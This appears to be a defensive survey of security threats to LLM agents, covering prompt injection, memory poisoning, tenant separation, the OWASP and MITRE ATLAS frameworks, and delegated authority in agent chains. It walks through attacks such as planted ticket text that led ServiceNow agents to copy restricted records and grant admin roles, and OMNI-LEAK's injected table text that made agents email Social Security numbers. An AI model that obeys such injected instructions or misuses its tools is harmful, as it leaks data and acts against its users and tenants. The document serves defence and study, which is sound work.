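# Security threats to LLM agents, persistent memory and multi-tenant deployments

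## Agents, persistent memory and tenants

A large language model (LLM) continues a passage of text by adding one token (a word or part of one) at a time until the answer is complete. A plain chatbot only replies to one person's messages until the conversation ends. Companies now also run LLMs as agents, which work in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool such as an email account or a database, and using the result to choose the next action. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, pass work to other agents, and serve many client companies from the same machines. Each of these abilities gives attackers an opening that a plain chatbot does not.

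### The context window

A model works only from its context window, the text it can take into account in one call. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the application has looked up, and the results of tool calls. The model retains nothing between calls. When a chatbot seems to remember an earlier remark, the program around the model has pasted the old turns back in. Windows have become very large. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a window of a million tokens, or several long novels, for Beam, a recent model from the company Reflection.

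All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark the source of each part with role tags (system, user, tool output and so on). They train models to give system text priority over user text, and to use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. These labels help, but they "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

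Telephone networks once had the same problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalled that they carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. The networks stopped this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem. Attackers used to type fragments of SQL, the language of database queries, into web forms, and the database ran them. With a parameterised query, the program fixes the structure of the query before adding the visitor's text, so the database cannot parse that text as a command.

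The fix for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that natural language has no such grammar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only a next token to predict.

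In an experiment reported in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a model's internal representation of a passage's role depended on the passage's style and hardly at all on its tag. The team wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Only the tags varied, so the probes could not learn from differences in style. The team then ran them on a short conversation about gardening. The probes gave the passages in which the model reasoned to itself an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags.

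Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% when they measured the most. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also ran a causal test on a related attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning. When they reworded the injected text to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

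Better training may not close the gap entirely. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible while instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a split. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks can become. A clean split would not be enough either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, by supplying a false value, such as a wrong bank account number on an invoice, that the agent then passes to a tool.

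### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, and needs no access to the application. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it, and the tool then recommends the candidate to the recruiter.

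Indirect injection is the bigger worry for agents, because much of their work involves reading text written by strangers. The user may also never notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant for any urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looks normal.

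The success rate of injection depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so their task was easier than that of most real attackers.

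Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* tested a much weaker attack, a single fixed message that poses as the user. Eleven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) carried out the attacker's goal in 0% to 45% of trials, though a 0% rate means only that this one message failed. Adding a short policy to the developer's prompt, telling the agent to treat tool output as data, cut the highest rate from 45% to about 5%.

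Attack success rates can vary just as widely for a single product. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against its model Claude Fable 5.1, on a benchmark of attacks from such competitions. For most other companies' models, the figure was between 24% and 53%. The security company Gray Swan then tested Anthropic's model with a stronger attacker, a program it had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. The program succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, or 12.80% when Anthropic turned on probes that check tool results for injected instructions.

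Without the probes, every successful attack came through an older model. The service reroutes requests to that model when they trip its filter for cyber misuse. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those worked. Regardless of the product's name, users of the service are exposed to attacks that work on the weakest model that may handle their requests.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third time running in the August 2026 list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), though recorded incidents remain fairly few.

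### The agent loop and its tools

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide for people who build and defend agents, lists planning, memory and tool use as an agent's typical abilities. An agent combines these in a loop. The program around the model assembles a context and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as "look up order 1182". The program carries out the request, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model outputs a final answer or the program stops the loop.

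Many products connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. A host application passes the model's requests to MCP servers, which provide data and tools, so the model never accesses a data source directly. The host can check a policy or ask the user before it lets a request through. One host can connect to several servers and give the model a single list of all their tools.

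The important difference between an agent and an ordinary web service is that the agent's model chooses each call based on whatever is in its context, some of which may come from a stranger. In a web service, a programmer decides the order of calls in advance.

An agent can also use another agent as a tool. When one agent's output becomes another's input or instruction, the two form an agent chain. For example, a coding agent might ask a database agent to describe a table, then use the reply to continue its work.

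### Memory and stored documents

Agents draw on three stores of text, which people often group together as "memory". The stores differ in who can write to them, which matters a great deal for security.

| | Who writes to it | How long it lasts | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context | The program around the model, using text from the developer, the user, tools and outside senders | Until the session ends | The model, in that session |
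| Long-term memory | Usually the agent, on instruction or on its own judgement | Until someone deletes it or it expires | The model, in later sessions, for one user or for many |
| Document store for retrieval | People or systems that publish documents | Until someone replaces or removes the document | The model, in any session whose query matches and whose permissions allow it |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a long-term memory system as a triple (S, W, R). S is the persistent store, W is a write function that turns the current context into an update to the store, and R is a retrieval function that returns some of the entries for a given query. Entries in S may be facts (a user's preferences, a company policy), experiences (what the agent did last time and how it turned out) or procedures (steps to follow for a kind of task). Procedures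 matter most because the agent executes them.

The same team found four triggers for W. Someone may tell the agent to remember something. The system prompt may contain a standing policy, such as "save relevant information", which leaves the model to judge what qualifies. The agent may compact a long conversation into a summary when the context window fills up or the session closes. It may also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first trigger needs an explicit request, so an agent can build up a good deal of memory that no person chose to save.

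Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches stored documents relevant to a request and places them in the model's context. Typically a program cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and picks the passages with the closest vectors. Long-term memory often works the same way, so the two can look identical on an architecture diagram, but they differ in how content gets in. A document store normally has an owner who decides what to publish, while memory accumulates as the agent works. This difference shrinks if a company feeds incoming emails or support tickets into its document store, because outsiders can then write to that too.

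### Tenants and users

A supplier that sells an agent service usually runs one copy of it for all its clients. Each client company is called a tenant, and its data and users should be kept separate from those of other tenants.

Users within one tenant also need to be separated, but the tenant controls that separation. A company may not want its warehouse staff to read payroll records, but it sets that rule itself and can relax it later. It cannot grant access to another tenant's records or check how well the supplier guards them. A leak between tenants may also give a company's data to a competitor it did not know was using the same service, whereas a leak between colleagues stays inside the organisation.

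An agent service can enforce one of these boundaries but not the other. For example, if it labels every memory with the company's name but not the user's, it may keep tenants apart but show one shopper's complaint to another.

### What each feature adds to an attack

An injected instruction can do little more than spoil a chatbot's answer unless the model has tools that it can be made to misuse. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An agent misused in this way is a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks.

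An injection on a web page works only while the page is in the model's context, so the attacker has to get it there every time. Dash and colleagues observe that a poisoned memory needs only one successful write, after which the agent retrieves the entry in later sessions. Researchers have attacked working agents by both routes. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, with methods that ranged from hijacking a browser agent to poisoning memory.

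Hostile text can spread further when agents are chained, because text that enters through one agent's inbox can reach the next as a request from a fellow agent. Gaire and colleagues describe hostile content that persists across tools, sessions and agents, and Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on injections that spread through agent networks as worms.

An attack on a shared service may harm other users at the same company, or other companies if the supplier fails to keep its customers separate. Gaire and colleagues expect containment to be especially hard in multi-tenant systems. Fewer measurements are available for shared services than for single-user agents. Dash and colleagues, for example, excluded memory stores shared by several users from their study.

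### A support agent for two companies

Suppose a supplier runs a customer-support agent for two online retailers, company A and company B. Each company is a tenant, and its users are the shoppers who write in and the support staff who log in to the supplier's console. The supplier wrote one system prompt for both companies, and each company added its own instructions on tone, opening hours and refund limits.

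A shopper emails company A about a lamp that arrived cracked. The supplier's mail program attaches A's label to the message, based on the address it was sent to, and opens a session. It then assembles the context from the system prompt, A's instructions, the shopper's email and any text from the attachments.

Next the program adds stored material from a document index and a memory store. Staff at both companies upload return policies, product manuals and internal notes to the index. Every passage carries a company label, and the search for this session should return only A's passages. The memory store also holds labeled entries for both companies. Some entries concern a single shopper ("prefers a replacement to a refund"), while others are working notes that apply to all of a company's cases ("a photo is enough proof of breakage").

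The support agent now has five tools. It can search the documents again, look up orders in A's order system, write to memory, send a reply, and hand a refund to a second agent. It cannot move money itself. For the lamp, it finds the order, checks the return policy and sends the second agent a message with the company label, the order number, the amount and a free-text reason.

The refund agent has its own system prompt and never reads the original email. It works from the hand-over message, looks up the order, and calls a payment tool that holds credentials for both companies' accounts and uses the label to choose between them. If a refund is above A's limit, a member of A's staff must approve it in the console. Below the limit, the refund agent pays it and returns a confirmation to the support agent.

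Both agents run on the same model servers, which handle requests for A and B at the same time. The servers keep a KV cache of intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. The session closes once the support agent has told the shopper that the money is on its way. The agent summarises the conversation and writes a short note to memory under A's label, where later sessions for A can retrieve it.

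## How the OWASP lists classify the risks

Security teams reviewing a product like this support agent often start from a published list of known risks. The best-known lists for AI applications come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. OWASP became known for its Top 10 list of web application risks, which it has revised every few years since 2003.

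An OWASP Top 10 is a ranked list of broad kinds of weakness. Each entry has a number, a description, example attacks and countermeasures. Developers, auditors, buyers and suppliers can use the numbers to refer to the same kind of weakness. A Top 10 is not a standard that a product can pass, and a team that addresses all ten entries may still have missed other weaknesses.

### Three editions of the LLM list

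OWASP published its first list for LLM applications in August 2023. The second edition, labelled 2025, came out in November 2024. It added entries on leaked system prompts and vector search, and dropped the separate entries on insecure plugins and model theft. It also renamed some entries, such as "overreliance", which became "misinformation".

OWASP's website dates the third edition 3 August 2026. Some accounts give 4 August, which *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) records as the date on the first cover. OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition when Eric last checked it on 12 August. An entry number is only clear with the year, because the numbering has changed. LLM08 meant vector weaknesses in the 2025 edition and now means hidden context exposure.

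The table below gives the current entries and the earlier ranks, which come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a web-security company.

| 2026 entry | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 1 | Direct and indirect injection, now including instructions hidden in images or audio and injections that persist in memory |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Confidential data that reaches someone through an unauthorised channel |
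| LLM03 Excessive Agency | 6 | Harmful actions made possible by more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | 3 | Compromised models, training data or software from third parties |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Tampering with the data or training that shapes a model, now including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use of computing that runs up costs or stops the service |
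| LLM07 Misinformation | 9 | False output that a person, program or agent acts on |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Disclosure of system prompts, tool descriptions and other text not meant for users |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the vector search behind RAG and agent memory |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | 5 | Programs that run or display a model's output without checking it |

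Unbounded consumption rose furthest, by four places. Agents have made this risk more expensive. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told the software-security company ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated model calls and retries of failed steps. Cohen said this can slow service for everyone else. On the shared support service, a flood of such requests to company A's agent could therefore delay company B's shoppers.

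Improper output handling fell furthest, although OWASP widened it. The entry now covers chat windows that automatically load images from web addresses in a model's answer. An attacker can make the model write stolen data into such an address, and loading the image then sends the data to the attacker's server. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the others had become more urgent.

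Under the renamed entry on hidden context, designers should assume that users can discover anything in the context window. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, adds that hidden text should never be the only control on what someone may do. For the two retailers, this means the system prompt can mention company A's refund limit, but the payment tool has to enforce it.

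### How OWASP ranked the 2026 entries

OWASP based the earlier editions on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, it also checked their vote against recorded incidents. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project behind the list, told ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The team then built classifiers to sort the incident records into categories. About 86% of the records (6,639) had enough detail to sort.

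The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data would not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to change an entry's rank when the vote and the incident data differed widely.

Misinformation had the widest gap. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, and it ended up seventh. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Mend.io attributes the gap to a blind spot, arguing that security staff think about attackers, while many damaging failures involve only a wrong answer that another system accepted. That probably explains part of the gap, but the choice of data may also have raised the count, since the public can easily see a chatbot's false answer and report it to a database of AI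 harms.

Prompt injection had the opposite problem. Practitioners voted it first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone.

The published weights do not fully explain how prompt injection kept first place. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident record. If OWASP had used a weighted average of the two ranks, with lower scores being better, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that entry ranked second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place.

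OWASP therefore cannot have only averaged the ranks. It may have combined vote shares and incident shares, in which case a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low share of incidents. It may also have adjusted the order by judgement. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determined every final place, whereas Invicti says injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count.

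### Why so few recorded injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to defence. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it wrote, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

Defences stop some attacks, as the probes did in the Gray Swan test of Anthropic's model, but defensive effort alone probably doesn't explain why few such attacks appear in the incident databases. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, and sensitive information disclosure still ranks high there.

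Other evidence also suggests that the defences are not strong. Every model in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues was vulnerable to some attacks. Invicti itself describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If the defences are this uneven, something else must be helping to keep the count low.

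Vulnerability databases may miss most injections, because they mainly list flaws in named products so that users know what to patch. An attack on one retailer's own support agent usually wouldn't be listed. The retailer may never notice the attack, and if it does, it can change its prompt without telling anyone.

How incidents were sorted may also matter. Prompt injection is a way of causing harm, and a report often describes only the harm. If a hostile email makes the support agent reveal a shopper's address, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under sensitive information disclosure, and it could file an unwanted refund under excessive agency. If the classifiers gave each incident a single label, many injections would have ended up in the second and third entries, both of which ranked high in the incident record.

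It is also possible that real attacks are still rare. Criminals have easier methods, such as stolen passwords, and many of the published injections came from researchers. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident data measures harm that has happened. If real attacks are rare, practitioners may be voting on what they have seen in demonstrations.

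OWASP could separate these explanations by labelling a sample of the incidents twice, once for the cause and once for the result. If many of the disclosure cases started with an injection, the way incidents were sorted would explain much of the gap. Comparing companies with and without injection defences would test the defence explanation directly. Without these checks, the low count is weak evidence either way. The better argument for keeping injection first is that attackers keep succeeding with it in tests, and a successful attack can do real damage through an agent's tools.

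### The model as component and as actor

OWASP now splits these risks between two lists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications treats the model as a component of an application. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications treats the model as an actor that can call tools, carry memory between sessions and affect other systems. The agentic list is labelled 2026, but OWASP published it on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. That makes it eight months older than the LLM list with the same label. More than 100 industry experts contributed to the agentic list, according to OWASP's *Resources Library*.

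Mend.io suggests deciding where a system belongs by asking whether it can call tools or other systems, whether it carries anything from one session to the next, and what it can write to and what depends on that. The support agent is an actor on all three questions, since it looks up orders, writes notes to memory and sends refund requests to a second agent.

Invicti says a team with agents needs both the LLM list and the agentic list. This is safer than Mend.io's view that an agent moves from the first list to the second, because an agent keeps all the weaknesses of the model inside it. The support agent, for example, still has a system prompt that can leak and a document index that can return the wrong passages.

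The two lists overlap. The LLM list includes excessive agency, which is about actions, and its 2026 entry on prompt injection also covers injections that persist in memory. As a result, one attack often falls under several entries. Suppose a shopper's email to company A plants a false note about refunds in the agent's memory, and the agent later pays out money because of it. The email is a prompt injection (LLM01), the note is memory poisoning (ASI06 on the agentic list), and the payment involves excessive agency (LLM03) if the agent had more power over refunds than it needed.

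OWASP also maintains a longer catalogue of threats to agents, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, with entries numbered from T1. The table pairs each entry on the agentic list with the closest threats in the catalogue. The pairing is based on the wording of the entries and is not an official mapping.

| Agentic Top 10 entry | Closest threats in the longer catalogue |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation |
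| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | T2 Tool Misuse |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | T3 Privilege Compromise; T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | T17 Supply Chain Compromise |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | T11 Unexpected RCE (remote code execution) and Code Attacks |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | T1 Memory Poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning; T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse |
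| ASI08 Cascading Failures | T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop; T15 Human Manipulation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors; T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems |

### The longer catalogue of agent threats

The catalogue came before the agentic Top 10 and goes into more detail. It gives attack scenarios and countermeasures for each threat. Readers can find the relevant threats by answering questions about their system, starting with whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. OWASP chose not to tie the catalogue to one threat modelling method. It recommends that practitioners pick one that suits them, and points to MAESTRO for agents.

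Three of the catalogue's threats have no close equivalent in the agentic Top 10. T4, Resource Overload, corresponds to unbounded consumption on the LLM list. T14 covers people who exploit delegation between agents to gain privileges, which the agentic Top 10 spreads across its entries on identity and communication. T8 covers actions that nobody can trace afterwards because the logs lack detail. Neither Top 10 has a separate entry for T8, which matters for a service like the retailers', where a disputed refund may involve two agents and a note written weeks earlier.

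Many summaries of the catalogue stop at T15, the last entry in the first version, from February 2025. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added T16, which covers flaws in the protocols that connect agents and tools, and T17, which covers compromised models, libraries and other components. An introductory passage in version 1.1 contradicts the addition of T17, because it still says that OWASP has added no separate threat for the supply chain since the LLM list covers it.

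The catalogue also uses the LLM list's 2025 numbers. For example, it links memory poisoning to LLM04 and LLM08, which now stand for supply chain and hidden context exposure. The entries OWASP meant are now LLM05 and LLM09.

### What the entries on agents, memory and tenants cover

Six topics on these lists matter most for agents that have persistent memory and serve several customers. The exact scope of each entry matters because a supplier may claim to have covered an entry after addressing only part of it.

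According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 entry on **excessive agency** covers damaging actions that follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs from an LLM". The three causes are excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The wording also covers model errors that no attacker caused.

In the retailers' service, the payment tool holds credentials for both companies, which is more permission than any single refund needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, recommends that downstream systems check every request against a policy and decide whether to allow it. The payment system would then have to confirm that a refund belongs to company A without relying on what either agent reports.

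Some practitioners disagree with this emphasis on limits. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that an agent needs plenty of freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve in advance behaviour that an agent generates afresh each time. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth replied in effect that permissions can stay fixed even when behaviour varies. A fooled agent that can reach one record does far less harm than one that can reach the whole database. Maccherone's point is a fair objection to approval steps that depend on predicting what an agent will do, but it is much weaker against narrow credentials, since an agent can look for faults and propose repairs without being able to pay money from another company's account.

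OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers flaws in how a system generates, stores or retrieves vectors. Attackers can use these flaws to insert harmful content, manipulate answers or reach sensitive data. According to SC Media, the 2026 edition covers agent memory and semantic search (search by meaning) as well as RAG. SC Media also mentions a risk specific to shared services, where an attacker may deduce things about another customer's documents despite login checks. This is one of the few places where the LLM list directly addresses separation between tenants.

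**Identity abuse.** ASI03 in the agentic Top 10 combines two threats that the longer catalogue lists separately. In T3, attackers "exploit weaknesses in permission management to perform unauthorized actions". In T9, they impersonate an agent or a user. Version 1.1 of the catalogue extended T9 to the "theft or misuse of a formal, persistent agent identity", such as an account that a company creates for an agent in its staff directory. An attacker who steals this account can call the company's systems directly, without getting past the model's safeguards.

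The confused deputy problem also falls under this heading. OWASP warns that agents often run under machine accounts, which may lack the session-based oversight applied to human logins.

**Memory poisoning** (T1) covers both short-term and long-term memory. OWASP distinguishes it from the poisoning of training data on the LLM list, because an attacker can alter an agent's memory while the agent is running. The entry includes attacks in which one user affects others through shared memory. In one scenario, which closely resembles the retailers' service, an attacker plants a false refund policy in the shared memory of a customer-service application, and other agents then apply it. OWASP does not separately consider, in this entry, a note that crosses from one client company to another.

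**Communication between agents.** In T12, attackers "manipulate communication channels between AI agents to spread false information", disrupt work or influence decisions. T16 covers flaws in protocols such as MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents. One such flaw lets an attacker bypass the user consent step.

OWASP's countermeasures for both threats include authentication, which proves who sent a message. This would stop a stranger from posing as the support agent, but the agent could still pass on a false reason for a refund that it had taken from a hostile email, because the message would really come from the agent. OWASP also advises validating the content of messages, which is the countermeasure to ask a supplier about.

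**Cascading failures.** T5 covers false information that a model makes up and that spreads through memory, tools or other agents. In OWASP's example, an agent wrongly judges a suspicious transaction to be legitimate, and other agents accept the judgement and act on it. ASI08 on the agentic Top 10 is broader and also covers other faults, such as a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. It concerns how a fault spreads and grows, so the original fault will usually fall under another entry. Fixing that fault does not address ASI08 unless the team also limits how far later faults can spread.

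### MITRE ATLAS and the crosswalks

The main alternative to the OWASP lists is ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of the methods hackers use against ordinary networks. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, without ranking them. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out.

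MITRE ATLAS covers memory poisoning under technique AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning. The technique has one variant for memory, which affects later sessions, and another for the current conversation thread. MITRE lists it under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system.

A developer can use an OWASP entry to look for a weakness before release, while an investigator can use ATLAS to record an attack step by step, from the hostile email to the false note in memory to the refund. ATLAS is less useful for deciding which weakness to fix first.

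OWASP has published two aids for moving between such frameworks. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK, the agentic Top 10, AIVSS (OWASP's system for scoring severity) and a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST. Invicti notes that each mapping refers to a fixed version of the other framework. A separate open-source crosswalk, which OWASP (2026) highlighted in a September announcement, links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in established security and compliance frameworks.

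A company can use these mappings to find which of its existing controls relate to a new risk, but it still has to test whether those controls work against the attack. For example, a regular review of staff access rights relates to excessive agency, but the retailers' supplier could pass that review every quarter while its refund agent kept using a payment tool with both companies' credentials.

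## Agent chains and delegated authority

When a retailer's support agent hands a case to the refund agent, it passes on content that a stranger may have written, such as the reason for a refund. Agents in the chain also pass on authority, which is the power to read records, send messages or move money on someone's behalf. An attacker usually needs both hostile content and excessive authority to do serious harm.

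A business can rarely keep hostile text away from an agent that reads customers' email. It can more reliably limit what the agent is allowed to do, because ordinary programs can enforce permissions without interpreting text.

### The confused deputy, step by step

Suppose each email to company A becomes a ticket. A shopper may see only their own ticket, and the support agent can open only the ticket it is answering. The refund agent can open all of company A's tickets, because it checks for repeated claims. This setup could allow a confused deputy attack.

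1. A dishonest shopper writes in about a broken lamp. The email also asks for the address in another shopper's ticket, worded as a detail that the refund team has to confirm.
2. The support agent cannot open the other ticket, so it copies the request into the free-text reason and hands the case over.
3. The refund agent treats the message as a request from a fellow agent and asks the ticket system for the other shopper's ticket.
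4. The ticket system checks the refund agent's account, which may open any of company A's tickets, and returns the ticket.
5. The refund agent puts the address in its confirmation, and the support agent emails it to the dishonest shopper.

The ticket system's check worked as intended, and nobody stole a password. The check verified that the refund agent was allowed to open the ticket, but it did not verify who the agent was acting for.

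Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on multi-agent systems in *SoK* and traced this kind of failure to the loss of a request's origin, purpose or scope along the chain. Each hand-over may look valid to the agent that receives it. The violation becomes clear only when someone follows the request from its origin to the final action.

### The intersection rule

The safe rule is that a chain may do only what the user, every agent in the chain and the task all permit. If P(x) is the set of actions that x permits, the chain's effective authority is

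P(user) ∩ P(agent 1) ∩ … ∩ P(agent n) ∩ P(task).

Under this rule, adding an agent never gives the chain more permissions. Without the rule, the chain has the union of its agents' permissions. The table applies the rule to the lamp.

| | Tickets it may read | Refunds it may request or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Their own | On their own orders, within company A's policy |
| Support agent | The one it is answering | On company A's orders |
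| Refund agent | All of company A's | On either company's orders, through the payment tool |
| Task (refund the lamp) | The ticket about the lamp | On the lamp, up to its price |
| **Effective authority** | **The ticket about the lamp** | **On the lamp, up to its price, within company A's policy** |

The shopper's permissions have to cover whatever company A has agreed the shopper may bring about. A shopper can't log in to the payment system, so if the permissions covered only systems the shopper can use directly, the intersection would be empty and nobody would get a refund.

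A program should also set the task's permissions before any agent reads the email, because a model that has read hostile text might widen them. This is easy for a refund but much harder for an instruction like "sort out this customer's problem", where nobody knows in advance which records the agent will need. Permissions for such tasks tend to be too broad to protect much or too narrow to let the agent finish.

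Most companies already record users' permissions, and enforcing those alone, without regard to the task, would stop the dishonest shopper above. But this fails when the attacker's text reaches an agent working for someone with more access than the attacker.

### ServiceNow's helpful agents

ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other internal work. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that a single ticket could make ServiceNow's Now Assist agents act against the company using them. These agents can find each other and divide up work, even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. Three defaults make this possible: the standard models support it, agents on the same channel join the same team, and newly published agents are discoverable.

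Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a new ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new ticket, and to find another agent if it couldn't.

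When the administrator ran the agents on the new ticket, the agents copied the restricted text into it, where the ordinary user could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents outside the company.

Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of the person who started the interaction. Intersecting the user's permissions with the agents' would therefore not have blocked the attack, because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets and the agents had the permissions they needed. Only limiting the agents to what the task required would have stopped them, since categorising one ticket does not require reading another.

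ServiceNow told Costello that it intended these behaviours, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Because there is no flaw to patch, customers have to change the settings themselves. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has an interest in the finding, but Costello names the settings and agents involved, so customers can check their own systems. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agent products, classes the finding as risk research, not an incident.

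### OMNI-LEAK

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and Toyota Motor Europe, measured how often a similar attack works. In its test system, an orchestrator agent divided up work between two others, one that turned questions into database queries and one that sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private table with their US Social Security numbers. If the user lacked the right privileges, the database agent could not read the private table or even tell that it existed.

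The attacker had no such privileges, so asking for the numbers directly would have failed. Instead, the team planted text in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask a harmless question, such as which department someone worked in. The database agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers, and instructed the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The orchestrator passed the instruction to the email agent.

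Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version that used the database's layout and one that did not. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five innocent questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. The table shows the average number of questions it took to produce one leak, with ranges covering the three database sizes.

| Model running all three agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not |
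|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

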